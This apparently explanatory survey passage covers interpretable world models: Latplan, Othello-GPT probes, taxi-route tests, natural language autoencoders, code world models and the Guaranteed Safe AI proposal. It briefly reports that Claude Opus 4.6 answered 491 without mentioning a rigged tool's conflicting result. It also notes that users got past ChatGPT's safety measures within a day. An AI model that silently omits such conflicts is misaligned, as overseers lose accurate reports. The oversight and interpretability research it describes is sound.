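| Eight tiles, digits | 72 | 6 |
| Eight tiles, mandrill | 100 | 9 |
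| Eight tiles, spider | 94 | 29 |
| LightsOut | 100 | 59 |
| LightsOut, distorted | 96 | 75 |

Asai and Fukunaga attribute the failures to the time limit, since the networks were slow. The networks also made mistakes. In the tile puzzles, the network that judged moves accepted 15% to 18% of the invalid ones, and adding a second network to screen out impossible states reduced this to 3% to 6%. Asai and Fukunaga checked the finished plans with programs that contained the rules of each puzzle and examined the decoded images.

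By 2021, Latplan could learn from a sample and still write its rules in PDDL. One example is a 14-move solution to a puzzle with 15 tiles, which the planner found using 200 bits and fewer than 400 actions. Asai and colleagues also report the average size of the rules that the final system learned:

| Puzzle | Bits in use | Rules | Conditions per rule | Effects per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100 | 2,366 | 42 | 42 |
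| Eight tiles, digits | 225 | 1,665 | 59 | 59 |
| Fifteen tiles, mandrill | 299 | 3,469 | 21 | 21 |
| LightsOut | 35 | 941 | 149 | 149 |
| Sokoban | 103 | 47,495 | 225 | 224 |

The bits in use are those that changed at least once across the test images. LightsOut has more conditions per rule than bits in use because its rules also include conditions on many bits that are always 0. Software could delete those conditions without losing anything.

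Sokoban is the extreme case, with about 21 million conditions and effects in total. The Apperception Engine needed only twelve rules for the movements in a small Sokoban game. People gave it more help, but much of the difference comes from the variables in its rules, which let one rule cover every block on every square. Each of Latplan's rules refers to specific bits. Asai and colleagues list this as a limitation, and note that Latplan needs retraining whenever a new object appears. Some learned actions also flip a bit whatever its value, which a single rule in this form can't express, so each such bit doubles the number of rules an action needs. In Sokoban, this turned 1,115 learned actions into more than 47,000 rules.

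### Explicit rules without known meaning

MuZero's states and rules are unreadable, but its moves and values are readable. Latplan is a real system with readable rules and unreadable states, a combination that Evans and colleagues left out of their list. It resembles the lock's table with labels K1 to K5, but it has thousands of rules, and its closest equivalent to a siren is a decoded image.

Latplan does well on access, one of the tests of scrutiny set out earlier. Its rules are also faithful to the planner's search, because the planner runs on them directly. But it fails the test of known meaning, which makes errors hard to find. If rule a7 should have required bit 17 to be 1, a reader would see nothing odd in the version above, and the planner would not detect the error either. The planner can guarantee the shortest plan according to its rules, but if a rule is wrong, the plan may contain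 an impossible move.

Explicit rules are useful even when nobody knows what the bits mean. Planning software can exploit the rules' structure to search faster, and an inspector can check whether a particular bad position is reachable by encoding an image of it and running the planner with that as the goal. However, she can't easily check whether any position with a block stuck in a corner is reachable, because she would have to express "stuck in a corner" in bits.

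### Giving the states a meaning

People may be able to name the bits afterwards, and Latplan's decoder makes this easy to try. An inspector could take the bits for many positions, flip bit 17 in each and compare the decoded images. If the flip always moves tile 3 in or out of the top row, she can name the bit after that effect. If the effect depends on the other bits, no simple name will describe it, just as no single number identified the state of the scrambled lock. In the eight-tile puzzle with digits, a move changed 7.5 bits on average, whereas the hand-written rule changes four facts: where the tile is and isn't, and which square is empty and which isn't. So the bits don't correspond one to one with the facts a person would choose. Researchers can also look for human concepts in a network's states with probes, which don't need a decoder.

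Training can also tie states to human concepts. Guei and colleagues' decoder is a mild form of this, since it pushes MuZero's states to contain what is on the board, with little loss of playing strength. But the states can also contain other information, which the decoded picture won't show.

Physically interpretable world models go further by aligning parts of the latent state with real physical quantities. A robot's model might have one number for its position and another for its speed. Ivan Ruchkin, who studies autonomous systems at the University of Florida, has an architecture for such models that combines neural networks with equations from physics. In an article about him, the university claims that these models are less likely to predict physically impossible events, work in a wider range of situations and are easier to combine with formal verification, which proves that a system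 meets a stated requirement.

The method does not need training images labelled with the true physical values. Ruchkin also proposes "foundation world models", which can be built using large language models without further training. The university says that, on two common benchmarks, such a model predicted safety violations better than standard world models and about as well as models that had learned from labelled data. Ruchkin is the university's own researcher, and the article gives no figures.

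A person can check a model's value for a physical quantity such as speed by measuring the real speed, but can't do this for an unnamed bit. The check matters more if training used no true values, because the label "speed" then shows only what the designer intended. It should also cover predicted states, because MuZero's latent states became less accurate with each step. But using physical quantities only works where people already have the right concepts. Speed and position are obvious choices for a robot, but it is much less clear what the numbers should stand for in a model that plays Go.

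## Othello-GPT and the taxi-route model, with decoded states and unknown rules

People can read Latplan's rules but don't know what its states mean. Othello-GPT is closer to the opposite case. It is a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers can read the board position from its activations, but they know much less about how it computes each new position.

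In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines games of this kind by a starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule (the game's transition function) that gives the next board after a move.

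Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the original Othello-GPT, which has eight layers and a vector of 512 activations for each move. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network was given no board, rules or information about which squares are neighbours, and was trained only to predict the next move. One version was trained on championship games and another on 20 million "synthetic" games of random legal moves. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time in the championship version, 0.01% in the synthetic version and 93.29% in an untrained network.

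Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network only on games that didn't begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Recovering the board with probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

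p = softmax(W x)

Here x is the vector of 512 activations and W is a matrix of learned weights. Multiplying them gives three totals, one for each possible answer, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong in its best layer:

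| Probe | Untrained network | Championship version | Synthetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because even random weights pass on some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might work out the board from that by itself. On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one, so most of its success on the trained networks must come from what they had learned.

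Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can decode the board accurately if each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, the probe got 99.6% of squares right in its best layer, compared with 75% for black and white.

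Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black if m × b = 1 and white if m × b = −1. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, so it can't compute this product from m and b. The information was there all along, but researchers had looked for each disc's color instead of whether it belonged to the player about to move.

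The result doesn't depend much on the size of the network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that a linear probe also works on an Othello-GPT with one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and report that all of them learned the board layout.

Training a probe requires the right answers, which for Othello-GPT come from an ordinary program that replays each game. An inspector can therefore only probe for facts she has already thought of. Choosing those facts is easy for Othello but much harder for a system whose states nobody can list in advance.

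### Changing the board inside the network

A probe shows that activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the maker of the scrambled door lock adds a sixth number to its code, which counts the wrong tries in plain figures but which nothing else in the lock uses. A probe would read the count perfectly, but changing that number by hand wouldn't affect the lock's behavior, because the lock calculates everything from the other five.

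Li and colleagues therefore intervened. They took an unfinished game, chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different disc there:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's answer is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. They repeated this in each layer from the fourth onwards, because the later layers would otherwise restore the original disc from the earlier moves. They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing moves and illegal ones as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

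The intervention worked even better on boards that no legal game can reach, where it cut the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence, because the training data can't have contained any moves for these boards.

With the better labels, Nanda and colleagues could do the same thing by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the direction that the probe associates with "mine", which left an average of 0.10 errors. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

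The network uses the board to choose its moves, but it also seems to have other methods. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where a probe could recover the whole board with the earliest layer where the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that the network uses shortcuts when few squares are empty, since most of those squares are then legal moves. Changing the board still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use the shortcuts alongside the board.

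### One general rule or many local ones

A person can state the rule for legal moves in one sentence, or write it out as 960 local rules, one for each combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. One of them is "if D3 is empty, D4 and D5 are yours and D6 is mine, then D3 is legal". The same 960 patterns determine which discs change colour.

Othello-GPT seems to compute the board with many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of it. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They couldn't rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

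Researchers have identified some parts of Othello-GPT's computation. Nanda and colleagues found that parts of the first layer pass on which squares have been played, and a probe can use this to tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. Other parts attend only to one player's moves. The network also represents which discs have just changed colour, and removing this information for one disc changes the predicted moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe later work by Singh and colleagues, who wrote a logical formula for each neuron in terms of the board. The neurons that check for trapped discs were mostly in layers 5 and 6. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, also tests neurons against rules about how many discs to flip in a given direction.

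One commenter on the report by Lin and colleagues argues that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this kind of network can do. This is plausible, because a program can apply one general rule in a loop, updating the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't do 60 updates in a row. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating this way would take as many layers as there are moves, so the network has to work out each board from the whole list of moves at once.

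An arrangement that is efficient for the network may still be hard for a reader to check. She could read 960 tidy rules in under three hours, at ten seconds each, and could compare each one with the rule book. The network's rules are less tidy because a neuron's formula only approximates when it responds, and the network's representation of the board depends on the sum of many neurons, some of which push the same square's value in opposite directions. She might find that one neuron is wrong about D4 and still not know whether the network is wrong, because other neurons may correct the error.

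Cao and colleagues instead trained linear probes to tell legal moves from illegal ones. The probes could also distinguish between kinds of violation, such as playing on a full square or trapping no discs. They decode whether a move is legal and how it breaks the rules, but don't reveal how the network determined this. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim and leave the corresponding intervention for future work.

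### Testing rules that nobody can read

One can test whether a network's transitions are right without reading them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a fact about finite automata that the L* algorithm also relies on. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. In the smallest automaton for the system, if two histories lead to different states, at least one continuation is possible after only one of them.

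Suppose a language model learns from the door lock's logs, which record each code or reset and what the bolt and siren did. It should give these answers:

| Log so far | State | Can the next entry be "wrong code, siren"? | Can the next two be "wrong code, silent" and then "wrong code, siren"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No wrong tries | No | No |
| Wrong | One wrong try | No | Yes |
| Wrong, wrong, reset, wrong | One wrong try | No | Yes |

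The last two logs lead to the same state. A model that counts wrong codes but ignores resets would predict the siren next after the longer log but not the shorter one, so it would fail the same-state test.

The first two logs lead to different states, but a model that confuses them would still predict the next entry correctly after both. The mistake would appear only in predictions two entries ahead.

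Most earlier tests checked only a model's next step. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four with seven columns, 1,000 rows and no winner to show how misleading this can be. A model that picks columns at random encodes nothing about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on routes between pairs of places in Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Each route gives a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "east, north". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The figures are percentages:

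| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded by probe | Same-state test | Differences the model drew that were real | Real differences the model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The models made some illegal turns, but so few that the share of legal turns rounds to 100%. All three are excellent by the usual measures. The first model also found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But when two histories led to the same place and had the same destination, it treated them consistently in only a tenth of cases.

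The same-state test is strict. It samples 30 continuations, and a model fails if any of them is possible after one history but not the other. A continuation counts as possible if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%, so a model that gives a turn 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other would fail. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and rules, but many of the failures behind a low score could still be small inconsistencies.

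They also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their software kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever a route allowed it, adding a false street only when a route made a turn that didn't exist. The resulting map had some streets whose directions didn't match their labels and others that would need flyovers. Routes from the true map, with random mistakes added at the same rate, produced a much better map, so occasional random mistakes don't explain the model's errors. But the software drew this map from routes, and nobody found such a map in the model's activations.

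To see whether the errors mattered, Vafa and colleagues gave the models detours. They kept every street but sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, as if its first choice were closed. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69% with 1% of turns replaced, and to 8% with 10% replaced. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced. The strange map came from this same model, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile.

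Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The synthetic version passed the same-state test 98% of the time, while the championship version almost never passed. When 10% of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, the synthetic version produced a valid game 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship version. The nonlinear probe recovered about 90% of squares from the championship version, so someone who read only the decoded boards would not expect that version to fail so often after a few unusual moves.

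The synthetic version's success suggests that its bag of heuristics adds up to nearly the right transition function, though nobody has managed to read that function as a whole. The tests can check unreadable rules, but they use only inputs and outputs, and someone has to supply the correct automaton for comparison.

### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted new positions nearly perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

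They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between planet and sun. To find out what law the model was following, they used software that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

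The comparison isn't quite fair. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from positions because it has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, which is easy to work out from the positions.

The same paper suggests why a decoded state can be incomplete. Vafa and colleagues trained a different kind of sequence model on Othello and then trained it further to output the whole board. Many of the boards it produced contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. A model trained to predict moves needs to represent only enough of the board to do that.

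### Turning activations into text

Probes test for properties that somebody chose in advance. Newer methods describe activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. They report that these oracles match or beat other interpretability methods at auditing tasks, in which an investigator looks for what is wrong with a model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the training data and recommends using activations from several layers and positions at once.

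A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a short text. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

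loss = ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

The reconstructor gets information about h only through the text, which makes the text an interpretable bottleneck. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the text leaves out a good deal. This text is separate from the reasoning a model writes as it works on an answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the texts with interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the text for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, then turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model's second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So the text reflected something that affected the output, although the edit didn't always produce a coherent new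 plan.

But the loss rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the vector, whether or not the text is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this its main objection. For example, with the scrambled lock, a verbaliser could describe the code for two wrong tries as "the door is on fire", and a reconstructor could learn to turn that sentence back into (1, −1, 3, 1, −1). With a different false sentence for each of the five states, the loss would be zero.

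Real autoencoders are not this bad, partly because they first learn from summaries of text. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the model's input. For example, a text might correctly identify the subject as Korean historical records but name a source that the input didn't mention. The researchers recommend relying more on general themes than on details, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

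*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the objection directly. A scoring model compared the true account of an activation with accounts of other activations, and ranked the true one higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four claims falsified, the model ranked the true one higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A text can therefore identify its activation reliably and still mislead a reader who believes every sentence.

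More training may not solve this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that as training continued, the texts became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that long training can make the texts worse for some auditing tasks. Their changes to the method reduced the number of false claims.

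A true description of an activation covers only the state. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks each claim in a text, but explicitly does not check whether the claims describe what the model computes next. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. To check whether this earlier result had determined the answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to use a different method to trace how one set of activations influenced another.

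## World models written as code, and the proposal that people audit them

Nobody has read the whole transition function of Othello-GPT or of the taxi-route models. A language model can instead write a system's rules as an ordinary computer program, which people can read even though the language model is still opaque. Some AI safety researchers want experts to audit world models of this kind before anyone relies on a powerful AI system.

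### The door lock as a program

Given a description of the door lock and some records of its use, a language model might write this in the programming language Python:

```python
def start():
    return {"tries": 0, "open": False, "alarm": False}

def step(s, entry):
    if entry == "reset":
        return start()
    if s["open"] or s["alarm"]:
        return s
    if entry == "right":
        return {**s, "open": True}
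    tries = s["tries"] + 1
    return {**s, "tries": tries, "alarm": tries == 3}
```

The state `s` has three named variables, and `step` is the transition function. `{**s, ...}` copies the state with some entries changed. Anyone who knows a little Python can see in the last line that the third wrong code sets off the alarm.

The language model also has to choose the state variables. Its choice gives the program seven possible states, while the rule table has five, because the program still stores the number of wrong tries after the door opens. Nothing uses that number until a reset clears it, so the lock behaves the same, but a reader has to work this out.

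The first version of a program is often wrong, so ordinary software runs it on recorded inputs and compares its predictions with what happened. Suppose the first version of the lock program ends with `return {**s, "tries": tries}`, which leaves out the alarm. After three wrong codes in a row, the program fails to predict the siren in the record. The software sends this mismatch back to the language model, which adds the missing entry. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a system for games with hidden information. The system sends back up to 20 mismatches at a time and allows at most three rounds of repair.

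But if no record contains three wrong codes in a row, the version without an alarm passes every test.

The finished program makes predictions without the language model that wrote it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with most such systems, in which the language model itself simulates the world. Another survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), adds that people can inspect and replay the program independently. If a planner searches with this same program, the program is faithful by construction, like the Apperception Engine's theories. Although the language model is opaque, that then doesn't affect what the program does. But because it is opaque, people can't justify trusting a line they haven't read by saying they know how the language model produced it.

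*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) calls these programs Code World Models and says they should lead to fast and interpretable agents. *Code World Model* (2026) explains that Meta's Code World Model is instead a language model that Meta's researchers trained on records of running Python programs so that it learns to simulate code, and that what it has learned is in its weights. The 2026 paper also uses the name for a third kind of system, in which a coding agent controls a visual world through code and a learned video model draws the pictures.

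### WorldCoder and PoE-World

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) describe an agent that writes a Python model of its environment and revises it as it gains experience. They tested it on task planning and on gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid of squares. They report that it needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model as they act. It could also adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

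WorldCoder's program has to fit the agent's experience and also be optimistic about reward. Tang and colleagues define this optimism as a logical constraint between the program and a planner. It is a sensible way to make an agent explore, but it means that people reading the code can't assume every line summarises evidence. For example, an agent that has never seen a door open might include a rule that opens it.

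*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared WorldCoder with a new method on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, in the second of which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. Each method started from a recording of less than a minute of play and could then collect up to 3,000 steps of its own. The position and speed of every object came from an object detector, which the researchers had to patch by hand for each game. So, like the original Apperception Engine, these programs start from ready-made symbols.

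WorldCoder writes one program for the whole game. PoE-World writes hundreds of small ones, called experts, each of which covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". It multiplies their predictions together:

p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Each p is one expert's probability for that observation, and each θ is a learned weight. Suppose the player's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One expert has the rule "when the player presses left on a platform, the speed is −2", and another has the rule "the speed stays as it was", which is 0 here. PoE-World turns each answer into probabilities with a peak at that answer. If the weights are 1 and 0.5, the calculation might be:

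| Speed | First expert | Second expert | Weighted product | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1^0.5 = 0.253 | 68% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.8^0.5 = 0.089 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1^0.5 = 0.032 | 8% |

Training chooses the weights that best fit the observed play and deletes experts whose weights are very low. These are the results for Montezuma's Revenge, with accuracy measured on 1,000 random frames:

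| | WorldCoder | PoE-World |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the world model | Under 100 lines | Over 4,000 lines |
| Whole next observation correct | 10% | 31% |
| Single attributes of moving objects correct | 58% | 76% |
| Reached the key | No | Yes, in 5 of 9 attempts |

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, PoE-World averaged −12.3 and WorldCoder −17, so both usually lost. A standard reinforcement learning method without a world model scored 17 after 20 million steps but never reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

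WorldCoder's short program has errors that a reader who knows the game could find in minutes. It lets the player fly around the map and fire bullets, which don't exist in the game. PoE-World's model handles platforms and ladders properly, but at ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 11 hours. The reader would also have to consider the weights, because the experts disagree and no single rule determines the prediction. This is a milder version of the problem with Othello-GPT's neurons. Each expert is exact and readable, but an error in one may not be an error in the whole model.

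PoE-World also has no latent states. Its experts work directly from the history of observations and actions. Adding a shared latent variable, such as how long the player has been falling, would change the input of every expert. Without latent states, the reader doesn't have to interpret invented ones like the Apperception Engine's p1 and p2, but she does have to work out which parts of the history each expert uses.

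### Ten games, five with hidden information

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for ten games. They invented four of the games, so Gemini couldn't have seen code for them in training. For each game, Gemini received the rules in English and records of five matches played at random. Software turned every recorded transition into a test and kept a tree of candidate programs. The next program to repair was usually one that had passed many tests or been repaired few times.

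The finished program supplied the rules for a tree search with 1,000 simulations per move. In the five games without hidden information, Lehrach and colleagues report that every program was correct and that the search played about as well as one using the true rules. In nine of the ten games overall, the search beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

The games with hidden information were harder. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the programs predicted correctly:

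| Game | Recorded games | New games | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 100 | 98 | 23 |
| Leduc poker | 100 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
| Gin rummy | 78 | 75 | 500 |
| Quadranto (new) | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Hand of war (new) | 100 | 98 | 144 |

For gin rummy, the paper's text gives 84% and 79%. The game has a complicated scoring procedure with several stages, and the language model used all 500 of its allowed calls without getting it right.

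In these games, a player also has to infer hidden facts such as an opponent's cards. The language model therefore wrote a second function that takes what a player has seen and proposes a sequence of hidden events that could have led to it. In the most difficult version of the experiment, the records never contained the hidden events, even after the game, so the software could check only whether the proposed events would reproduce what the player saw. In Bargaining, the inference function passed this test for every recorded game but only 67% of the time in new ones. Someone who read the code would see hidden states that the language model had made up, with only indirect evidence that they matched the real ones.

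### Programs that pass every test and are still wrong

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied how much damage one missing rule can do. He gave a small strategy game a tiebreak that decides the winner by material when a game reaches its length limit. The tiebreak decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

A program without the tiebreak can pass every test on random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner considered. But it won only 40.4% of 4,800 games, when a program with the full rules would have won 49.5%. Most of these measurements come from a hand-made program that plays the same way as the incomplete one a language model wrote. Aguilar Martín then confirmed the effect with programs taken directly from the language model.

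He gives a formula for the expected harm:

harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the share of random games in which the rule matters and N is the number of games in the test. The second factor is the chance that none of the N games reveals the rule. For r = 2.5%:

| Games in the test | Chance of missing the rule |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.6% |

Lehrach and colleagues used five games, but they also supplied the written rules, so their language model didn't have to discover every rule from examples. This matters because Aguilar Martín's language models could translate rules into code but did not infer the missing tiebreak, even from examples chosen to show it.

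Reading the code might reveal the missing tiebreak, but only to some readers. The description that the language model received also omitted it, so anyone who compares the code with the description will find no discrepancy. Someone who has played the game could notice that the program does nothing special at the length limit.

Aguilar Martín also built a game, Beacon, to show how badly tests on random play can miss faults. A program with a faulty function for inferring hidden states passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games in the test with one played by a trusted planner, four checks failed and exposed the fault. So the choice of test games can matter much more than their number.

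The word "verified" can be misleading in this research. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenWorld, a framework for building such programs. OpenWorld accepts a program if it runs without breaking any declared invariants (conditions that must always hold). A second language model can also critique the program against the rules. In three test worlds, the accepted programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step directly made at least one error in every run. Such errors are to be expected, because a predictor that is wrong on 5% of steps has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

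However, when a small language model wrote the programs, the framework accepted all of them although none was right in every case. The door lock shows how this can happen. "The door is never open while the siren is sounding" is a reasonable invariant, but the version without an alarm never breaks it. Schwoebel and colleagues say that their checks don't prove a program matches the real system. They also train language models on data from these programs, and warn that a program with subtly wrong rules would be "a confidently-wrong teacher".

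### When the agent doesn't have to use its program

In the experiments by Lehrach and colleagues, the search uses the program to choose each move. A coding agent, however, can keep a program but choose moves without using it. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent a set of abstract games that come with no instructions. The agent had to keep a Python model of each game, check it against all its observations, and regularly replace special cases with general rules. It solved 15 of 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4.

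Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, then tested which of these requirements helped. One version of the agent only had to keep notes in English, though it could still write short programs when it wanted to. The scores below combine levels completed with efficiency compared to humans, on a scale up to 100:

| GPT-5.5's reasoning effort | English notes | Notes and program | Notes and program, with simplification and replay checks |
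|---|---|---|---|
| High | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| Extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program but not the checks lowered the scores. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, even the version with only English notes completed every level. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so the models may have seen the games in training, and Rodionov doesn't claim that the results would carry over to unseen games.

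Nothing forced the agent to plan with its program. It chose its own actions, and Rodionov's software did not check how the program contributed to each one. A person who reads the program therefore learns how the agent described the game, perhaps accurately, but not necessarily why it made a particular move.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using explicit world models to show that powerful AI systems are safe. It argues that testing alone can't do this, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, people tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

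Their proposal has three components. Suppose an AI system controls all the doors in a bank:

- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, such as "no stranger gets into the vault".
- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

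The specification "the bolt never draws back without the right code" concerns only the lock's inputs and outputs, so one can check it against the lock program. The specification "no stranger gets into the vault" also depends on what people do. A stranger might follow an employee through the open door while the lock works perfectly, and the verifier can't account for this without a model of how people behave.

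The AI system can remain opaque, since the verifier only has to show that the system's actions meet the specification. People scrutinize the world model and the specification instead of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people must be able to trust the world model, so ideally it should be interpretable.

They rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

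| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans made |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps generated with machine learning, that human experts have audited in full |
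| 4 | Models of real phenomena with formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world |

MuZero's model would be at Level 1, because it makes predictions that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, and cite WorldCoder as one example. They think this could scale well, since AI systems would do most of the work. They also think the programs might be readable by default, because language models learn from code people wrote.

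They place such a program at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending partly on how thoroughly people audit it. So more auditing can move a program from Level 2 to Level 3 without any change to its code, which fits the idea that transparency depends on the reader as well as the representation. But when they describe the levels, they don't say what an expert has to do to audit a model "fully". If reading every line and agreeing with it is enough, the lock program without an alarm could pass, because the lines it does contain are all correct. To catch this error, an auditor has to start from the real lock and check whether the program covers everything the lock does.

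### Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI

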